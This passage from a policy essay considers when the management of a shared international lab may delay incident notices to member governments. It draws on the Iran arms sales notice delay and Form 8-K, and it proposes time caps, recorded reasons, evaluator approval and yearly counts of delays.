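The first reason is weak, because a staged notice allows management to report what it knows and add the rest later. Kwon came to the same view. The need to repair a flaw is a better reason, but there may be very little time to do so. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between detecting a software flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If that is even roughly right, a lab that waits a week to repair a flaw in secret leaves its members exposed to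 anyone else who finds it. It also means that attackers could use a leaked notice within hours, so management has a good case for withholding the technical annex until a repair is ready, but a much weaker case for withholding the warning.

Member governments can object that a power to delay notices would apply to the news they most need. They also could not judge during a delay whether it was justified or merely convenient, because they would not know that anything had happened.

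An open-ended power to delay notice is especially dangerous. In January 1986 President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and directed the CIA not to inform Congress. The law allowed him to skip prior notice if he informed the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion" afterwards. Congress learned of the sales about ten months later, after a Lebanese magazine exposed them. Justice Department lawyers then concluded that the wording left the timing almost entirely to the president.

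Three limits would meet most of the objections:

- **A fixed maximum.** A delay would end after 72 hours and could be renewed once. The notice would then go out automatically, so that management would not have to decide to send it.
- **Recorded reasons.** Management would write down the reasons when it asked for the delay, and every member would receive them with the late notice.
- **Outside approval.** The resident evaluator would have to agree within eight hours. Without agreement, management would have to send the notice.

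Approval should not be left to one member's officials. Form 8-K does this by letting US officials approve national-security delays. An evaluator approved by two thirds of the members would be harder for the host to control.

The charter should also make each delay as narrow as possible. In the case of the seconded employee, the evaluator might approve a delay for the suspected government alone. The other nine would receive the notice on time and could help trace the copied data. After 72 hours, or six days at most, the suspected government would receive the same notice with the reasons for the delay. It would probably be angry, particularly if the employee turned out to be innocent.

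Nine governments would also have to keep a secret from the tenth for up to six days, and one of the nine might be an ally of the tenth. If the evaluator thought a leak likely, it could restrict the notice to a cleared group drawn from three or four members with no close ties to the suspected government. The case for the shorter limit would be stronger if the group were smaller.

A yearly count of delays would help expose abuse. If management had delayed notice to one member five times and never to the host, the council could ask the evaluator to explain each case.
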